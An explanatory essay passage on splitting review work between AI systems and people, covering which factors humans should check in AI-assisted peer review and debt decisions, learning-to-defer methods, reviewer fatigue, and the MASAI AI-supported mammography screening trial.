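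In this test, an AI model extracted a score for each aspect from reviews that people had written years earlier, after reading the whole paper. No reviewer actually answered three questions. The people who wrote the reviews also gave the overall scores that the statistical model had to predict. A reviewer who has decided to reject a paper will usually find something wrong with its evidence, so the extracted scores probably predict the outcome better than fresh answers would.

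Tan and colleagues checked this by using one reviewer's comments to predict the average score from the *other* reviewers. Three aspects still gave 89–95% of the improvement from all ten. But once the AI had scored a paper, one reviewer's opinions on all ten aspects improved the prediction by only 0.016 to 0.043 points. The large gains in the table therefore depend on having every reviewer's comments, and on those same reviewers setting the score.

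The test doesn't show that anyone would save time. Someone judging whether evidence supports a paper's claims still needs to read most of the paper, so Tan and colleagues make no claim about hours saved. The savings could be larger where each factor has its own evidence, such as when one part of a medical decision depends on a blood test and another on a scan.

A deeper problem is that the formula treats human judgement as the truth, even though reviewers often disagree. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments at NeurIPS, another AI conference, where two committees independently reviewed about a tenth of the submissions. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

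AI reviewers can also be right where people are wrong. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of whether criticisms were correct, significant and backed by evidence, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human had, though the AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human. If an AI found a gap in a proof that all three reviewers had missed, this would count in Tan and colleagues' data as the AI failing to predict the reviewers, and the formula might then send more questions about proofs to people.

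The formula can't distinguish knowledge from taste, either. *PaperCritic* (2026), a project to train AI reviewers, treats soundness as the most objective part of reviewing, and interest and clarity as subjective. If reviewers' tastes affect both how significant they find a paper and the overall score they give it, asking them about significance will improve the prediction without necessarily improving the decision.

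The formula also leaves out fatigue, giving the same value to a reviewer's first answer of the day and her hundredth. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

The aspects nobody asks about get only the AI's assessment. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) describes a successful partial check as evidence about the whole product, not a guarantee. If a draft has one false claim among ten and a reviewer checks three at random, she has a 30% chance of checking the false one. With 30 claims, the chance falls to 10%. Tan and colleagues recommend that people fully review a random sample of cases, since an AI model's mistakes tend to recur from case to case.

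### A rare error that voids the decision

Ethics and societal impact was the aspect closest to a precondition, since it includes whether the authors had the approvals they needed. The formula never selected it in the main test. Only 1.6–3.8% of reviews discussed it, so the human scores hardly varied, and the formula gives almost no value to aspects with so little variance.

Many preconditions have this problem. Suppose a debt office fails to serve a notice in 1% of cases. If we score service as 1 or 0, its variance is 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, before we subtract whatever the AI can predict. Service would need a weight of about 4 for the formula to give checking it the same value as checking the first factor in the earlier example.

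Officials may have given service of notice far less weight in past decisions than the law does. If they rarely checked for it, they will have approved invalid orders as readily as valid ones, and service will appear not to matter in the data. A linear model also lets strengths offset weaknesses, so a well-reasoned order with no notice could still get a decent score, even though the missing notice can legally undo the whole order.

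The trouble comes from predicting a score that doesn't reflect how costly void orders are. Squaring the error isn't always to blame, because it gives large errors extra weight. If the predicted outcome were the actual cost of each decision, a few very expensive void orders could dominate the calculation.

An alternative is to estimate how much loss each check prevents per minute:

saving per minute = chance of an error × its cost × share of errors caught ÷ minutes spent.

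The following numbers are invented to illustrate the comparison, and the costs could be in any unit:

| Check | Chance of an error | Cost of an error | Share caught | Minutes | Saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition | 1% | 100 | 80% | 1 | 0.8 |
| Merits | 10% | 5 | 50% | 20 | 0.0125 |
| Precondition, after software has removed most errors | 0.01% | 100 | 80% | 1 | 0.008 |

In the first two rows, errors on the merits are ten times as common, but a minute spent checking the precondition saves 64 times as much. This is the best case for the proposal, and it doesn't need a very attentive reviewer. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. A reviewer who caught that share of precondition errors would still save 0.136 per minute, about 11 times as much as a minute spent on the merits.

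The order reverses in the third row, where software has cut the rate of precondition errors to 0.01% and the precondition check saves less per minute than the merits check. With these numbers, the two checks save the same amount per minute when about one decision in 6,400 has a precondition error. The precondition check may also catch a smaller share of errors, because a person who only reapplies the software's rules, as the officer in New South Wales did, will miss any error those rules missed.

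Some preconditions also take much longer to check. If the officer needs 20 minutes to find out whether a withdrawal would cause hardship, the saving in the first row falls to 0.04 per minute, which is about three times the saving per minute from the merits check, down from 64 times.

The calculation ranks checks but doesn't show that any of them is worth doing. If the losses from errors were measured in minutes of someone's time, even the first check would take more time than it saved, because it would use a minute to save 0.8 of one. An agency that always did the check with the highest saving might also never look at the merits, although by these numbers errors on the merits cause it a loss of 0.5 per decision.

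Another option is to keep the most serious failures out of the ranking. Tan and colleagues suggest "protected" factors, which people assess whatever the formula recommends. Protecting ethics used one of the three questions and raised the average error with GPT-5-mini from 0.475 to 0.487 points. Adding a fourth question brought it back to 0.475. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a framework for deciding when a company can rely on an AI agent, allows a separate limit on the chance of a severe failure, which applies however good the average result is. A debt office could, for example, require that no more than one order in 10,000 go out without a valid notice. It could meet that limit with software, people or both, and wouldn't have to put a price on a void order.

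### Sending whole cases to a person

Most research on dividing work between people and AI deals with whole cases. In *learning to defer*, a program learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to an expert. Mou and colleagues explain the standard rule, which is that the program passes on a case if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the program's best answer. If the program gives its diagnosis an 85% chance of being right and a radiologist would be right on 90% of similar scans, the radiologist should decide.

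The two approaches use people's time differently. Suppose a conference has 1,000 papers and enough reviewer time for 3,000 judgements, each on one aspect of a paper. It could ask about three aspects of every paper, or all ten aspects of 300 papers. The first plan gets some human judgement on every paper but requires people to read all 1,000, while the second leaves 700 unread. Sending people whole cases is therefore attractive when reading the file takes most of the time, while asking about separate factors is attractive when a person can answer each question from one or two documents, as with many preconditions.

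The best evidence for the whole-case approach comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, AI rated the risk of each scan. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. The AI also helped the radiologists detect cancers.

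Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to the usual two readers. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round, or within two years, were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. That difference could easily be chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI did not make this rate much worse. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the arrangement also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44.2%.

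This trial is much stronger evidence than the peer-review test, because the researchers could see who turned out to have cancer rather than relying on a radiologist's opinion. But the AI decided only how many people would read each scan, and a radiologist still read every one. The trial also can't show how much of the benefit came from sorting the scans and how much from the AI's help with reading them.

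When AI handles some cases alone, the result depends on how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. One question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave an answer and a confidence level, and cases below a chosen level would go to a clinician. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. But to reach a target of 76%, clinicians would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, apparently because Sonnet 5's errors were easier to pick out by its confidence.

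Such figures also depend on how well people do on the cases they get. Suppose an agent keeps 70% of cases and gets 75% of those right. If clinicians get 90% of the others right, the total is 79.5%. If they get only 60% right, the total is 70.5%, and the company would do better to leave those cases to the agent if it could get more than 60% of them right. Chatrath and colleagues let a company measure or assume the clinicians' success rate, and have it state how high that rate must be for the system to meet its target. Companies should measure the rate if they can, because the cases an agent passes on are likely to be the hard ones.

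Some newer methods account for fatigue, which Tan and colleagues' formula leaves out. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) models an expert whose accuracy first rises as she warms up and then falls with each case she handles. A program using this model can reserve her for the hard cases. Mou and colleagues' program instead tracks how often the expert has recently been right. In their test on chest X-rays, this raised a standard measure of accuracy from 0.792 to 0.836, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1.

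The radiologist in that test was simulated, and Mou and colleagues exaggerated her fatigue to make the methods easier to compare. They also replayed real answers from three people who had labelled photographs. Accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, though the smallest gain could be chance. They acknowledge that as the expert tires, the program decides more cases alone, so human oversight falls late in the day. And if the program stops sending her cases, it can't detect that she has recovered after lunch.

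Researchers have also tried deferring parts of a case to a person. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) builds on programs that identify simple features, such as "red" and "round", and then use them to reach an answer, such as "apple". The program learns which features to leave to a person, who may also make mistakes. An agency could combine this idea with the whole-case approach by having software pick out doubtful benefit claims and send an official only the doubtful points in each. The official would open fewer files and read less of each. But a claim that the software wrongly classified as safe would get no human check unless it came up in a random sample.
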